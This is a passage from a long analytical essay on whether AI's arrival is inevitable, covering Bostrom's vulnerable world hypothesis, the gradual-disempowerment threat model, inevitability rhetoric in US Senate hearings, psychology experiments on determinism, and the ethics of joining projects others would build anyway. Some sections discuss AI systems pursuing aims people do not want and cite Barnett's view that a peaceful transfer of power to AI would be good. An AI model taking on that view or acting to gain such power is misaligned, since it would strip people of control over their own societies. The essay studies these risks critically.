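Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a reason to want some of these powers. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been good or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if physicists had learned in the 1930s that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, given that no government could have banned all three.

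Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. States can't reliably stop individuals before they act, and the world can't reliably solve problems that require every major state to cooperate. Better policing would address weapons that a few people could make at home, and stronger global governance would address dangers from states, such as a weapon that gives an advantage to whoever strikes first.

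Partial policing might not be enough. Suppose that a million people could build a devastating weapon, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in any year. The chance of at least one attack in a year would be about 63%. If the police stopped 99% of attempts, that chance would fall to about 1%, but an attack would still be more likely than not within 70 years. Bostrom therefore imagines a world where everybody wears cameras and microphones, and software looks for suspicious behaviour. He doesn't recommend building this now, and he doesn't claim to know whether any possible technology would by default destroy the civilization that invents it. If there is such a technology, though, a world that can't steer technological development will eventually invent it.

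### Whether people are getting better at steering

People might also gradually acquire the ability to steer. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas describe a possible "choice transition", after which deliberate choice would determine which large forces shape history. They argue that physics, biological evolution and early culture had no foresight, but that people can now plan and carry out a Moon landing or the eradication of smallpox. People still do this well only at small and medium scales. Those living in the 1870s probably did not hope for a world of nuclear weapons, social media and climate change for their great-great-grandchildren.

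Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think three things hold people back: they understand too little about long-run consequences, care too little about them, and coordinate too badly. All three are matters of degree, and AI could help by improving forecasts and negotiations. They guess a choice transition is very likely at some point. It wouldn't require a single ruler, since an informed democracy might manage it, but the choice might also be made by a small group or by nonhumans.

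Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, used this idea against Barnett and colleagues. He accepted that humanity is poorly coordinated now, but objected that their essay ignores a trend towards more deliberate collective action. He argued that a civilisation capable of such action could choose which technologies to develop. In his view, the outcome depends on a race between people building tools for coordination and people making human labour worthless.

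The evidence for such a trend is mixed. Assadi observes that political units have grown from bands to empires to superpowers, though no state has ever ruled the world. The Montreal Protocol is a clear success, but the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons has just lapsed. People's ability to coordinate also has to grow faster than the difficulty of the problems, and technology increases both.

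### How people could lose influence

Kulveit and Douglas also think that the trend could reverse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of society without any AI system rebelling. The mechanism works roughly like this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but largely because nothing works without human labour and thought.
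2. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most of this work. Firms and governments that keep people in charge lose ground to those that don't.
3. Income goes to the owners of AI instead of to workers, and governments raise their revenue from AI profits.
4. People have less to withhold, so their strikes, purchases and votes carry less weight.
5. Companies that profit from AI use their wealth to influence laws and opinion, which speeds up the replacement of people.

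In the United States, household spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay for work has stayed near 60% of it for over a century. Household spending depends largely on pay, so if pay's share of the economy falls towards zero, spending will fall too unless the government redistributes a great deal. This fall can begin before AI can do the work, because students and employers stop investing in skills they expect machines to replace.

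Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the first, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the second, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems use these more profitably. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls the loss of influence effectively irreversible. Irreversibility is harder to establish than the loss itself because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they also have no realistic means of regaining influence.

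The blogger thezvi agrees with the argument. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he calls gradual disempowerment the baseline scenario even if every AI system does what its user and developer want, and he doubts that humans would survive it for long.

### Replies to the argument

The claim that institutions serve people because they need them is hard to reconcile with serfdom, since lords needed serfs for centuries and still treated them badly. Another explanation for better treatment is that firearms made mass armies worthwhile, so rulers needed ordinary men as willing soldiers. This is not very reassuring, since AI could replace soldiers too. Kulveit adds that different kinds of power are partly interchangeable, because a government whose income doesn't come from its population can hire troops to control that population.

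Oil states are the closest existing examples of governments that don't depend on taxing their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the units of text that AI models process, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a lot of oil money on their citizens but given them little say in government. Those citizens' disempowerment looks more relative than absolute. Norway has oil wealth and a strong democracy, but it was a democracy before it found oil. The comparison supports the paper's advice to pass the tax before governments lose their reason to do so.

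*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that gradual disempowerment is a useful way to look at other risks but not an important risk of its own. In the plausible versions, either AI systems pursue aims that people don't want, or a few people end up with all the power, so not everyone is disempowered. Kulveit disagrees, because he thinks gradual disempowerment could happen even if each system does what its developer wants and approves. For example, a company's AI could faithfully maximise profit while competition stops the company's directors from asking for anything else. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* does concede that, until now, a culture that made people unable to work would have died out, and that this limit disappears once machines do the work.

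Jedlička criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* much as Kulveit criticised the Mechanize essay, for being technologically determinist and underestimating people's ability to act together. He says the feedback loops it describes only ever make things worse, although threatened people organise and push back, as English textile workers did by breaking machines in 1811–12 and Hollywood's writers did by striking in 2023, partly over AI. He adds that today's threatened workers are often highly skilled and may be better placed to organise, and that the European Union, China and the United States are unlikely to lose control at the same speed or in the same way.

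Both his examples also show the limits of resistance. Parliament sent troops against the machine-breakers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The writers won restrictions on AI, but they had leverage because studios still needed their scripts. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where leverage comes from, resistance is most likely to work before AI has replaced the people resisting.

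People could also live on investments or state payments instead of wages. Barnett expects nearly everyone to be able to live on dividends, welfare, charity and jobs where customers prefer a human. He also thinks a peaceful, legal transfer of power to AI systems would probably be good, or at least morally neutral, so for him much of what *Gradual Disempowerment* describes is not a catastrophe. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours that people who depend on state payments would have to become something like full-time activists, with each group lobbying for a larger share.

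Perhaps AI advisers would warn people in time and help them cooperate. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* asks whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve when everyone gets smarter together. If every state in an arms race had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats could negotiate an end to it. The diplomats could also compete to make threats that can't be withdrawn, and a state with a weaker diplomat might refuse any complicated deal for fear of a trick. Nobody has evidence yet about which effect would be larger.

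### What success could cost

An authority able to stop dangerous technology everywhere could also stop its political opponents everywhere, because the surveillance that finds bomb-makers can also find dissidents. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, thinks a worldwide totalitarian government would be much more stable than earlier totalitarian states. Its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with or escape to, and it could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind a rival.

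A world government could do harm without being cruel. The economist Robin Hanson notes that legal systems, software and firms tend to decay as they age, much as organisms do. A better firm can replace a decaying one, but nothing outside a world government could replace it. Elections and competition between regions might slow the decay, as they do within some countries today, as long as the central authority still allowed them.

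Global steering could also make mistakes permanent. A world authority founded in 1700 would probably have protected slavery, which most powerful states then allowed, but later generations could at least have reversed that after its founders died. Assadi points out that AI systems needn't age, and that their owners could reset them if their goals drifted. This would solve Kaczynski's problem of successors who want something else, but such successors are also how societies abandon bad ideas. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis similarly worried that humanity's final power over nature would really be the power of a few people to shape everyone born after them.

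Delaying AI would also delay its benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent 1% of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in 600,000 more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.007 percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, that threshold rises to about 0.37 points. Someone who expects enormous medical gains and very little danger can therefore reasonably oppose even a short delay.

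Most of these dangers grow with the authority's power, so a treaty on one activity is much less risky than an authority that governs everything. Assadi thinks working toward coordination between states may be more promising than working toward a world government. He also warns that the effort may achieve little, because if competition has mattered more than decisions in the past, people should doubt that their own decisions will stop it.

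### Keller's frozen water

In *Water Above the Ocean*, the determinist Keller accepts that ways of producing things shape societies. Rice growing, for instance, needs shared irrigation, while wheat suits separate family farms. But Keller rejects the conclusion that Barnett and colleagues draw from their stream analogy. A lot of water sits in lakes and glaciers, although in theory it should run down to the lowest point, and some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. Similarly, the Amish still live in the United States and refuse many modern technologies despite strong incentives to change.

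The Amish survive partly because American law stops richer neighbours from seizing their farms. Keller notes that in an earlier age someone would have conquered them. The government has removed some of the competitive pressure on them, much as Assadi's world government might do for everyone.

Keller also compares how countries left the British Empire. Britain was too small to keep its empire forever, so independence was coming anyway. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, but India's independence led to hundreds of thousands of deaths and displaced millions of people. Local conditions explain much of the difference, but decisions about timing probably mattered too. Britain had planned to leave India by June 1948, but its last viceroy brought the date forward to August 1947, which left officials only weeks to prepare for partition.

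For the same reason, *Water Above the Ocean* argues that slowing the transition to AI and preparing for it better could be worthwhile even if nobody can prevent it. The paper also acknowledges that delay has drawbacks. Keller expects unions to fight self-driving cars that could save millions of lives, and doesn't want the United States to stop AI development on its own. Keller would rather see democracies with fair elections control AI and pass laws against the worst dangers, such as engineered plagues, while useful technology spreads as fast as possible.

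## What belief in inevitability does to people and to policy

Believing in technological determinism doesn't have to make people passive, since Keller is a determinist who still wants democracies to control AI. But many critics think it usually does. The blogger Rundle quotes an article on workplace technology that calls determinism "politically dangerous" because it fosters "passivity, quiescence, and resignation", followed by cynicism and despair.

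In *Progress Without People*, the American historian David Noble argued that people see technology as a burden from the past or a promise for the future, and so forget that they can make decisions about it in the present.

Noble's best evidence comes from *Social Choice in Machine Design* (1979), a study of metal-cutting machines that follow instructions on tape. In the late 1950s, forecasters expected most American machine tools to work this way within about twenty years, but the actual share was under 2%. Managers had also hoped the machines would take skill and control away from machinists, but somebody still had to correct the machines constantly. He warned that anyone who accepts the promoters' forecasts gives up the chance to delay or redesign the technology.

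He also compared two factories that used the same type of machine. At General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, managers often locked the controls so that operators couldn't edit the programs. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, operators edited them routinely. In 1971 the Norwegian metalworkers' union had hired a government-run computing centre to study the new systems, and the union later won the right to take part in decisions about them. The Norwegians didn't regard the technology as fixed. But their union was the most powerful industrial union in the country, so the comparison can't separate the effect of belief from the effect of power. People with power probably find it easier to believe that they can change things.

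In *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, Dotson (2015) describes a vicious circle. People who think nobody can control technology leave the decisions to companies and experts. Technology then changes without their having any say, which confirms their belief. Dotson doubts that better information would break the circle, and suggests giving people practice at assessing technology in their own communities. As a precedent, he cites Indian villages whose residents came to care more about protecting forests after they began to manage them. His account is plausible, but he does not test it.

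### Experiments on determinism

The best-known experiments on belief in determinism concern free will, not technology. In 2008 the psychologists Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler asked 30 students to read either a passage calling free will an illusion or one that didn't discuss free will. The students then did 20 sums on a computer. The experimenters told them that because of a fault, the answer would appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar. Those who had read the passage against free will let the answer appear about 14 times, and the others about 10 times. In a second experiment, with 122 students, some participants marked their own tests and paid themselves a dollar for each correct answer. Those who had read deterministic statements took more money.

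Other researchers have mostly failed to repeat these results. Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues reported in 2020 that they were largely unsuccessful across five studies with about 2,500 people. Nicholas Buttrick and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 621 people and published their results the same year. They found a difference in cheating of less than a tenth of a standard deviation, compared with roughly nine tenths in the original.

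A later meta-analysis by Oliver Genschow and colleagues, including Schooler, combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Reading arguments against free will reduced people's belief in it by 0.29 standard deviations. After correcting for small samples and for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the researchers found little evidence that this changed how people behaved.

These experiments may be too small to detect an effect. If lowering someone's belief in free will by one standard deviation raises cheating by 0.2 standard deviations, then a text that lowers belief by 0.29 standard deviations would raise cheating by only 0.058. By a standard rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. Detecting an effect this small would therefore take nearly 5,000 people per group, while the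 largest of Nadelhoffer's five studies had 982 people in total.

Even a reliable effect would be weak evidence about what belief in AI's inevitability does. Someone can believe firmly in free will and still think that no government can stop AI, and cheating on a test is a different behavior from giving up on politics.

Research on political action is a closer analogy. In 2008 Martijn van Zomeren and colleagues combined earlier studies of protest and found a correlation of about 0.34 between believing that a group's action can succeed and being willing to take part. Much of that evidence doesn't establish which causes which, and taking part may also make people more hopeful. Sean Westwood and colleagues tested something like inevitability in a game where voting cost a little money. Fewer people paid to vote when a forecast gave one side a high chance of winning. That supports the critics,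 though an election forecast concerns a single day, and people can spend years opposing a technology.

### Approving of what seems certain

Belief in inevitability might also make people like what they expect to happen. Before the 2000 US presidential election, Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost surveyed 288 Democrats, Republicans and people with no party. They gave participants differing accounts of George W. Bush's and Al Gore's chances of winning. Partisans rated the other party's victory as more desirable the more likely it seemed, and their own candidate's victory as less desirable when it seemed unlikely. People with no party showed no such effect. A second study found a similar pattern among students expecting a change in tuition fees.

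In 2018 the psychologist Kristin Laurin published three field studies that compared people's views just before and just after an expected change took effect. San Francisco residents became more favourable to a ban on plastic water bottles once it began. Americans became more positive about Donald Trump's presidency once he took office. Smokers in Ontario recalled doing about 15% of their smoking in places such as restaurant patios when Laurin asked before a ban on smoking there, but only 8% when she asked afterwards. They had apparently revised their memories to make the loss seem smaller.

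The people in Laurin's studies all knew the change was coming, and their attitudes still shifted when it arrived. If people respond to AI the same way, forecasts of automation may make them somewhat more accepting, but automation itself would have a larger effect.

People's response to a change also depends on how certain it seems. In a 2012 experiment, Laurin, Kay and Gráinne Fitzsimons told some participants that a lower speed limit would definitely come into force, and others that it probably would but that legislators might still reject it. Compared with people who heard nothing about its chances, the first group liked the new limit more and the second group liked it less. People seem to accept a restriction they can't avoid but resist one they might avoid. So a company that calls AI inevitable may reduce opposition if people fully believe the claim, but increase it if they see even a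 small chance of stopping AI.

None of these studies is about AI, and only the bottle ban involves a product. They mostly concern government decisions, which have a date and an official who announces them, whereas AI arrives gradually and no vote decides whether it will.

### What people believe about AI

Surveys offer more evidence about how powerless people feel than about whether they think AI's course is fixed. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, about six in ten American adults said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives. But 55% said they wanted more control, which suggests that many still cared. The survey had no question about whether governments could change AI's direction, and someone may feel powerless as a consumer but still expect a law to work. No published experiment seems to have tested whether changing people's belief in AI's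 inevitability affects what they do about it.

Evidence about politicians is more direct. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a proposed pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. Leach concludes that belief in inevitability leads senators to rule out slowing AI down or limiting AI companies' power.

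The hearings show that industry witnesses and senators talked this way, but not how often, because Leach gives examples instead of counts. They also don't show that the talk changed policy. Blumenthal was predicting what politicians would do, and he was right about the pause. In September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley also proposed that a new oversight body license developers of advanced AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose testimony Leach reads as assuming inevitability, had called for a licensing agency at the first hearing. So Blumenthal and Altman both thought that AI was coming but that the government could set conditions. Congress didn't pass the proposal, and the hearings alone can't show whether the reason was fatalism, lobbying or ordinary disagreement.

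Leach also finds a contradiction in the industry's testimony. Companies say that nothing can stop AI, yet they warn that strict regulation would hold back innovation. The two claims are compatible if the first is about the world and the second is about the United States. Dally, for example, wanted to preserve the American lead. But then the companies concede that regulation can change who builds AI and when, which is a kind of steering.

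Inevitability is not only an industry theme. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared one text from each of three rival camps:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects superhuman AI to wipe out humanity unless governments halt its development.
- The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expects technology and free markets to bring abundance unless regulators get in the way.
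- The Distributed AI Research Institute expects AI to deepen existing inequalities unless communities take control of research.

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each camp treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its own remedy, and that this crowds out more flexible policies. They recommend monitoring AI systems continuously and adjusting the rules in response. They also cite earlier research that found official AI strategies in China, the United States, France and Germany all present AI as inevitable.

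One text per camp is a small sample, though, and Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers. They also call the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's position fatalistic, which is hard to reconcile with its demand for an international "off switch". The institute is no more fatalistic than a doctor who says that a patient will die without surgery. These texts describe what will happen unless people act, so they are calls to action and may well make readers less passive. The danger is instead that readers will think only one action is worth taking and ignore smaller measures that could help.

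### How a belief can make itself true

In 1998, MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* warned of a "law of self-fulfilling prophecy", under which technological trends become inescapable if everyone thinks they are. Suppose, for example, that a project needs $60 billion and 100 investors have $1 billion each. Those who invest get back $3 billion each if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails, so investing is worthwhile if the chance of success is above one third. If they all put the chance at 30%, nobody invests and the project fails. If they all put it at 40%, everybody invests and the project has the money it needs. Either way, the outcome seems to confirm the investors' decision.

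In *The inevitability fetish*, the political theorist Jodi Dean argues that AI companies depend on the belief that AI is inevitable. They need billions of dollars for data, computing and energy before anyone knows what all of it will be used for, so they tell investors that AI is certain to come. Without that claim, they would raise less money, and AI would become less certain. Dean adds that the claim leads the public to think resistance is pointless and builders to think their project is realistic and worth the risks.

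Inevitability alone is a weak sales pitch, however. If AI will arrive whoever pays for it, an investor has no particular reason to hurry or to fund one company over another. The pitch also has to describe a race in which the first company to succeed takes most of the profit. Dean includes this race in her account, and it is probably what persuades investors.

Dean also separates three claims that people often treat as one: that nobody can stop AI, that nobody should stop it, and that everyone should build it as fast as possible. Barnett and colleagues hold all three. The claims are independent. People can't prevent death forever, for example, but they still try to postpone it. In Dean's view, people on the political left who accept the first claim end up asking only for small improvements, such as a basic income, and repeating what powerful people want them to believe.

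Claims of inevitability benefit others besides companies. *Prophets of Inevitability* says forecasters earn book contracts and lecture fees, while their audiences get the comfort of thinking the future is already settled. According to *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, venture capitalists and the US National Science Foundation both encourage inventors to make deterministic promises. Critics of technology have similar incentives, because confident predictions of disaster appeal to funders and make good opinion pieces. It's a mistake to dismiss a forecast just because someone profits from it, since someone usually benefits from the opposite forecast too.

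Computer chips are a fairly clear case of a forecast that helped to fulfil itself. In 1965 the American engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. From the early 1990s the industry published shared roadmaps based on that trend. An equipment maker could plan for a certain date because it expected the other suppliers to be ready by then. This shared belief coordinated the companies' work, but it couldn't remove physical limits. Progress became slower and more expensive as components approached the size of a few dozen atoms, and the industry published its last roadmap of this kind in 2016.

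A belief that resistance is useless can fulfil itself in a similar way, by persuading opponents not to act, but it can also turn out to be wrong. *Prophets of Inevitability* criticized a magazine article that treated the loss of privacy as settled and proposed to "let the chips fall where they may". Twenty years later the European Union began to enforce a data protection law with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. The pessimists were right about the trend, since companies now collect far more personal data than they did in 1998, but they were wrong that no general legal remedy was possible.

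### What acceptance can do

Speaking to 80,000 Hours, Dafoe replied to the objection that talk of inevitability leaves citizens unable to imagine something different. He said people who want to change history need an accurate idea of what they can change. With "a naive model of what's possible", he argued, they will spend their effort where competition counteracts it just as strongly. He would rather direct that effort where it has a lasting effect.

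His career fits this advice. He left the Centre for the Governance of AI, which he had founded, for Google DeepMind because he thought he could have more influence by advising the people who make important decisions. He believes that competition shapes long-run history, but also that individuals matter a great deal at pivotal moments. His example doesn't prove anything about other determinists, but it shows that someone can accept strong constraints and still look for places where they don't hold.

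Acceptance can also bring relief. In 2009 Dylan Smith and colleagues published a study of patients who had just had a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel through an opening in the abdomen. Over the next six months, patients with permanent colostomies became more satisfied with their lives, but those whose colostomies were potentially reversible did not. Hope of a reversal seems to have kept the second group from adapting. Again this is only an analogy, because citizens may make a policy more permanent by accepting it, while a patient's acceptance has no such effect on a colostomy.

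A shared belief about the future can also help people work together. *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* describes research by Lisa Messeri and Janet Vertesi on NASA scientists and engineers, who project their current work into the future and treat the result almost as a fixed plan. This helps teams cooperate on missions that take many years and protects them from constant worry about money and setbacks. The plan is useful partly because people treat it as more certain than it is. But limited budgets and political supervision restrain NASA's plans, and AI companies have fewer such checks.

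### Which effect is larger

Suppose that 100 campaigners divide their time equally between two goals, so that each gets the work of 50 people. Someone then convinces them that the first goal is hopeless. If 30 of them quit campaigning and the other 70 move to the second goal, which is achievable, it gains the work of 20 people. Dafoe's advice helps if the first goal really is hopeless and fewer than half of the campaigners quit. But if the first goal was achievable, it has lost all its support. Whether the advice helps therefore depends on how many people quit, where the others go, and how accurate the advice is.

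An experiment could measure the first two. Researchers would recruit people who already care about AI policy and give each person one of three texts at random. One would argue that AI's course is fixed. Another would explain which measures are likely to work and which are not. The third would describe AI without discussing control. A month later, everyone would get real opportunities to write to a legislator, give money or attend a meeting, with a choice of measures to support.

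If the first group did less than the third, that would support Noble. If the second group did as much as the third but chose measures that independent experts had rated as more achievable, that would support Dafoe. The study would need about 2,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 17% in the share of people who act.

Checking whether the advice is accurate would take longer. Researchers could ask legislators and experts now which AI measures they consider impossible, then count how many of those measures governments later adopt. They would also have to record whether anyone tried to pass each measure, because a measure that failed after a serious campaign is much better evidence of a real constraint than one that everybody dismissed in advance.

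## Responsibility for building what others would build anyway

Someone who believes that nobody can stop AI may do more than give up campaigning. They may take a job building it, and defend the choice like this:

1. Somebody will build this technology whatever I do.
2. My building it therefore makes no difference to what happens.
3. An action that makes no difference isn't wrong.
4. So I may build it.

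The second step assumes that a replacement is certain to turn up, and that it doesn't matter if the replacement works more slowly or builds something slightly different. The third step assumes that only outcomes count.

### The idle argument

An ancient version of this reasoning relied on fate instead of replacements. The Roman statesman Cicero, in *De Fato* (translation of 1942), describes what Greek philosophers called the idle argument. If a sick man is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor, and if he is fated not to, a doctor can't help. One or the other is fated, so calling a doctor is pointless. The philosophers called it idle because anyone who followed it would never do anything.

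Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher of the third century BC, believed in fate but rejected this conclusion. He distinguished simple facts from complex ones. If it is a simple fact that Socrates will die on a certain day, he will die then whatever he does. But it is a complex fact that Milo will wrestle at Olympia, because Milo can't wrestle without an opponent. Recovery can be complex in the same way. If the man is going to recover because a doctor treats him, calling the doctor is as much a part of his fate as getting better.

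Other philosophers weren't satisfied. Carneades argued that if earlier causes settle everything, nothing is in anyone's power. Since something clearly is, he concluded that not everything happens by fate. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends a later version of the idle argument as a real problem for the Stoics. But Chrysippus's reply is enough to show that an action can have a point even if its result is certain, since the result may be certain only because of what people will do.

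The arrival of advanced AI would be a complex fact in this sense. Advanced AI wouldn't arrive if no engineers worked on it, and Barnett and colleagues expect it to arrive because they expect engineers to build it. Determinism alone therefore doesn't excuse an engineer for helping to build it. The engineer also has to show that somebody else would do the same work, which is a claim about the job market.

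### George and the keener chemist

In *Against Utilitarianism*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams describes a case in which others would do the work anyway. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, but he is in poor health and can't find a job. His wife works to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the post will go to someone without such scruples, who would probably push the research harder.

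Utilitarians, who judge actions by their effects on everyone's wellbeing, seem committed to telling George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would develop more slowly. Williams doubts that this is the right answer, and he particularly objects that utilitarians would find it obvious.

George's case depends on two numbers. Let r be the chance that the employer finds a replacement, and q the amount the replacement would achieve as a fraction of what George would. By taking the job, George adds this share of one person's work to the project:

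1 − rq

If George would certainly be replaced by someone who would achieve 20% more, his net contribution is −0.2 of his own output, so he slows the project by joining it. If the replacement would be equally productive but there is only an 80% chance of finding one, his net contribution is 0.2 of his output, so he speeds the project up.

Refusing a job usually reduces the number of people doing the work, but by less than one. An employer who loses a candidate may have to offer higher pay to get another, and then can't afford as many people. Suppose a 1% rise in pay leads employers to hire 1% fewer people and draws 4% more people into the field. One refusal then reduces the number of people doing the work by 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. If the same rise draws in only 0.25% more people, the reduction is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. Meta's enormous offers for a single AI researcher suggest that the supply of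 such people responds weakly to pay. "Someone else would do it" is therefore a poor excuse for the researchers companies most want to hire, though a better one for a junior programmer with hundreds of rivals.

The excuse that someone else would do the work anyway can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose a hundred chemists would each refuse to work on weapons if they didn't expect the others to accept. Because they all expect this, all of them will apply, and each will be right that someone else would have taken the job.

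### Glover on making no difference

In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his 1975 English paper, Glover (2003) examines the same excuse, that someone else would do it anyway. He points out that it would also permit working as a hired killer or a police torturer, since someone else is always willing to do those jobs. But he thinks it is hard to refute for anyone who judges actions mainly by their consequences.

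Glover first separates making no difference from making a very small one. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. Feeling guilty, on the next raid each bandit instead takes a single bean from every plate. Nobody would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed no one, although the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that when harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for a share of it, however small. Voting is different, because a candidate who wins by a thousand votes would have won just as completely by 999.

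When a technology arrives is a matter of degree, like the beans. If a thousand engineers together bring full automation forward by a year, each is responsible, on average, for nearly nine hours of that year.

Some people answer the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover thinks this doesn't help, because the answer depends on how one describes the action. It would be terrible if every scientist worked on chemical weapons. But if the only scientists who did so were those who would be replaced by someone equally able if they refused, the weapons would develop just as they do now.

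He puts more weight on side effects. A scientist who turns the job down can look for the most useful project available, while the person who takes it instead probably wouldn't have chosen work for its usefulness. Colleagues may also think better of weapons research if someone they respect joins it, and worse if that person refuses on principle. A scientist who refuses can also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite.

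Glover also considers a scientist who takes the job to do it badly, working just hard enough not to get fired. He warns that constant deception is hard to confine to one part of life. The scientist may also become disgusted with himself, however good his reasons, and people who lose their self-respect find it harder to act morally.

One refusal can also make others more likely, an effect Glover calls a spiral. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too. Similarly, a company may find it harder to recruit researchers after several well-known ones have turned it down. Nobody can predict which refusal, if any, will start a spiral.

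Glover admits that side effects don't always settle the matter. He allows that taking the job may be justified if the scientist is obscure, has a large family and has hardly any chance of other work. George is in almost exactly this position. Williams agrees that the utilitarian can't use side effects to avoid the uncomfortable answer that George should take the job, because hardly anyone would notice what George did.

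Real weapons research may be easier to condemn than George's job. Schummer (2018) argues in *Ethics of Chemical Weapons Research* that such research is wrong by both utilitarian and duty-based standards, although it is still legal and common. If he is right, even someone who cares only about consequences can usually refuse such work, and George is a rare exception.

### Integrity and complicity

Williams himself objects that utilitarians leave out the idea that each person is specially responsible for their own actions. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) uses the term "negative responsibility" for the utilitarian doctrine he rejects, that people are also responsible for what they could have prevented others from doing. George has built part of his life around opposing chemical warfare. If he has to drop that commitment whenever someone worse applies for a job, other people's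 plans determine what he does. Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams’ “Against Utilitarianism”* quotes Williams's complaint that utilitarianism "cannot coherently describe the relation between a man's projects and his actions".

Refusing can look self-indulgent if other people suffer for it. In another of Williams's cases, soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners, and their captain offers to release nineteen if a visitor called Jim will shoot one. Glover thinks Jim should accept. He says people can admire someone who can't bring himself to do it and still think he made the wrong decision. He is harder on anyone who would refuse in order to preserve their integrity when accepting would save nineteen lives.

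Integrity is also a poor guide to whether a project is wrong. It gives an engineer who dreads full automation a strong reason to refuse to work on it, but gives no such reason to Barnett and colleagues, who welcome it. Someone sincerely committed to a terrible project would show integrity by carrying it out.

Arguments about complicity focus on the project a person joins rather than on the person's conscience. On this view, someone who knowingly helps with a wrong shares responsibility for it, even if it would have happened anyway. A getaway driver can't defend himself in court by proving that the robbers had a second driver waiting. If ten people commit a crime that any nine could have managed, it would be strange to excuse each of them because the other nine were enough, since nobody would then be responsible for something they all did on purpose.

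Glover discusses a related principle from the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person can let lies come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover objects that the principle relies on a doubtful distinction between doing harm and allowing it. If Jim refuses, the prisoner he would have shot dies anyway, along with nineteen others.

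The objection works well against a person who could prevent harm by taking part, but it is much weaker against someone who takes part and prevents nothing. Most people who say "someone else would do it" are in the second group. They get a salary from the project and can't point to anyone who is better off because they joined.

Complicity requires that the project be wrong, however, and people disagree about whether building AI is wrong. Complicity also comes in degrees. An engineer who builds the tasks that train models to replace office workers contributes more directly to automation, and with a clearer idea of the purpose, than an electrician who wires a data centre.

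### Joining in order to influence

The best argument for joining a project one fears is that a replacement would care less about its dangers. If all cautious people refused, only incautious people would work on it. A cautious engineer inside an AI company can notice a problem that outsiders never hear about, and can argue against a release before it happens. If the company needs the engineer, it may make concessions to keep them. The engineer also learns enough to advise governments later. Someone who stays out of the project gives up these opportunities.

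The atomic bomb is a discouraging example, because neither leaving the project nor staying and objecting stopped the bombing of Japan. In late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project after learning that Germany wasn't close to having a bomb, and the work continued. In June 1945 several scientists who had stayed wrote the Franck Report, which urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. The government bombed Hiroshima two months later. Rotblat later helped found the Pugwash conferences, which brought scientists from both sides of the Cold War together to discuss arms control, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them.

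Experts can also influence a project without working on it. Military researchers developing defoliants drew on the plant research of the American botanist Arthur Galston. While working at a university, Galston campaigned against the spraying of Agent Orange in Vietnam, which the United States suspended in 1970. He concluded that worried scientists should stay involved with the uses of their discoveries to the end.

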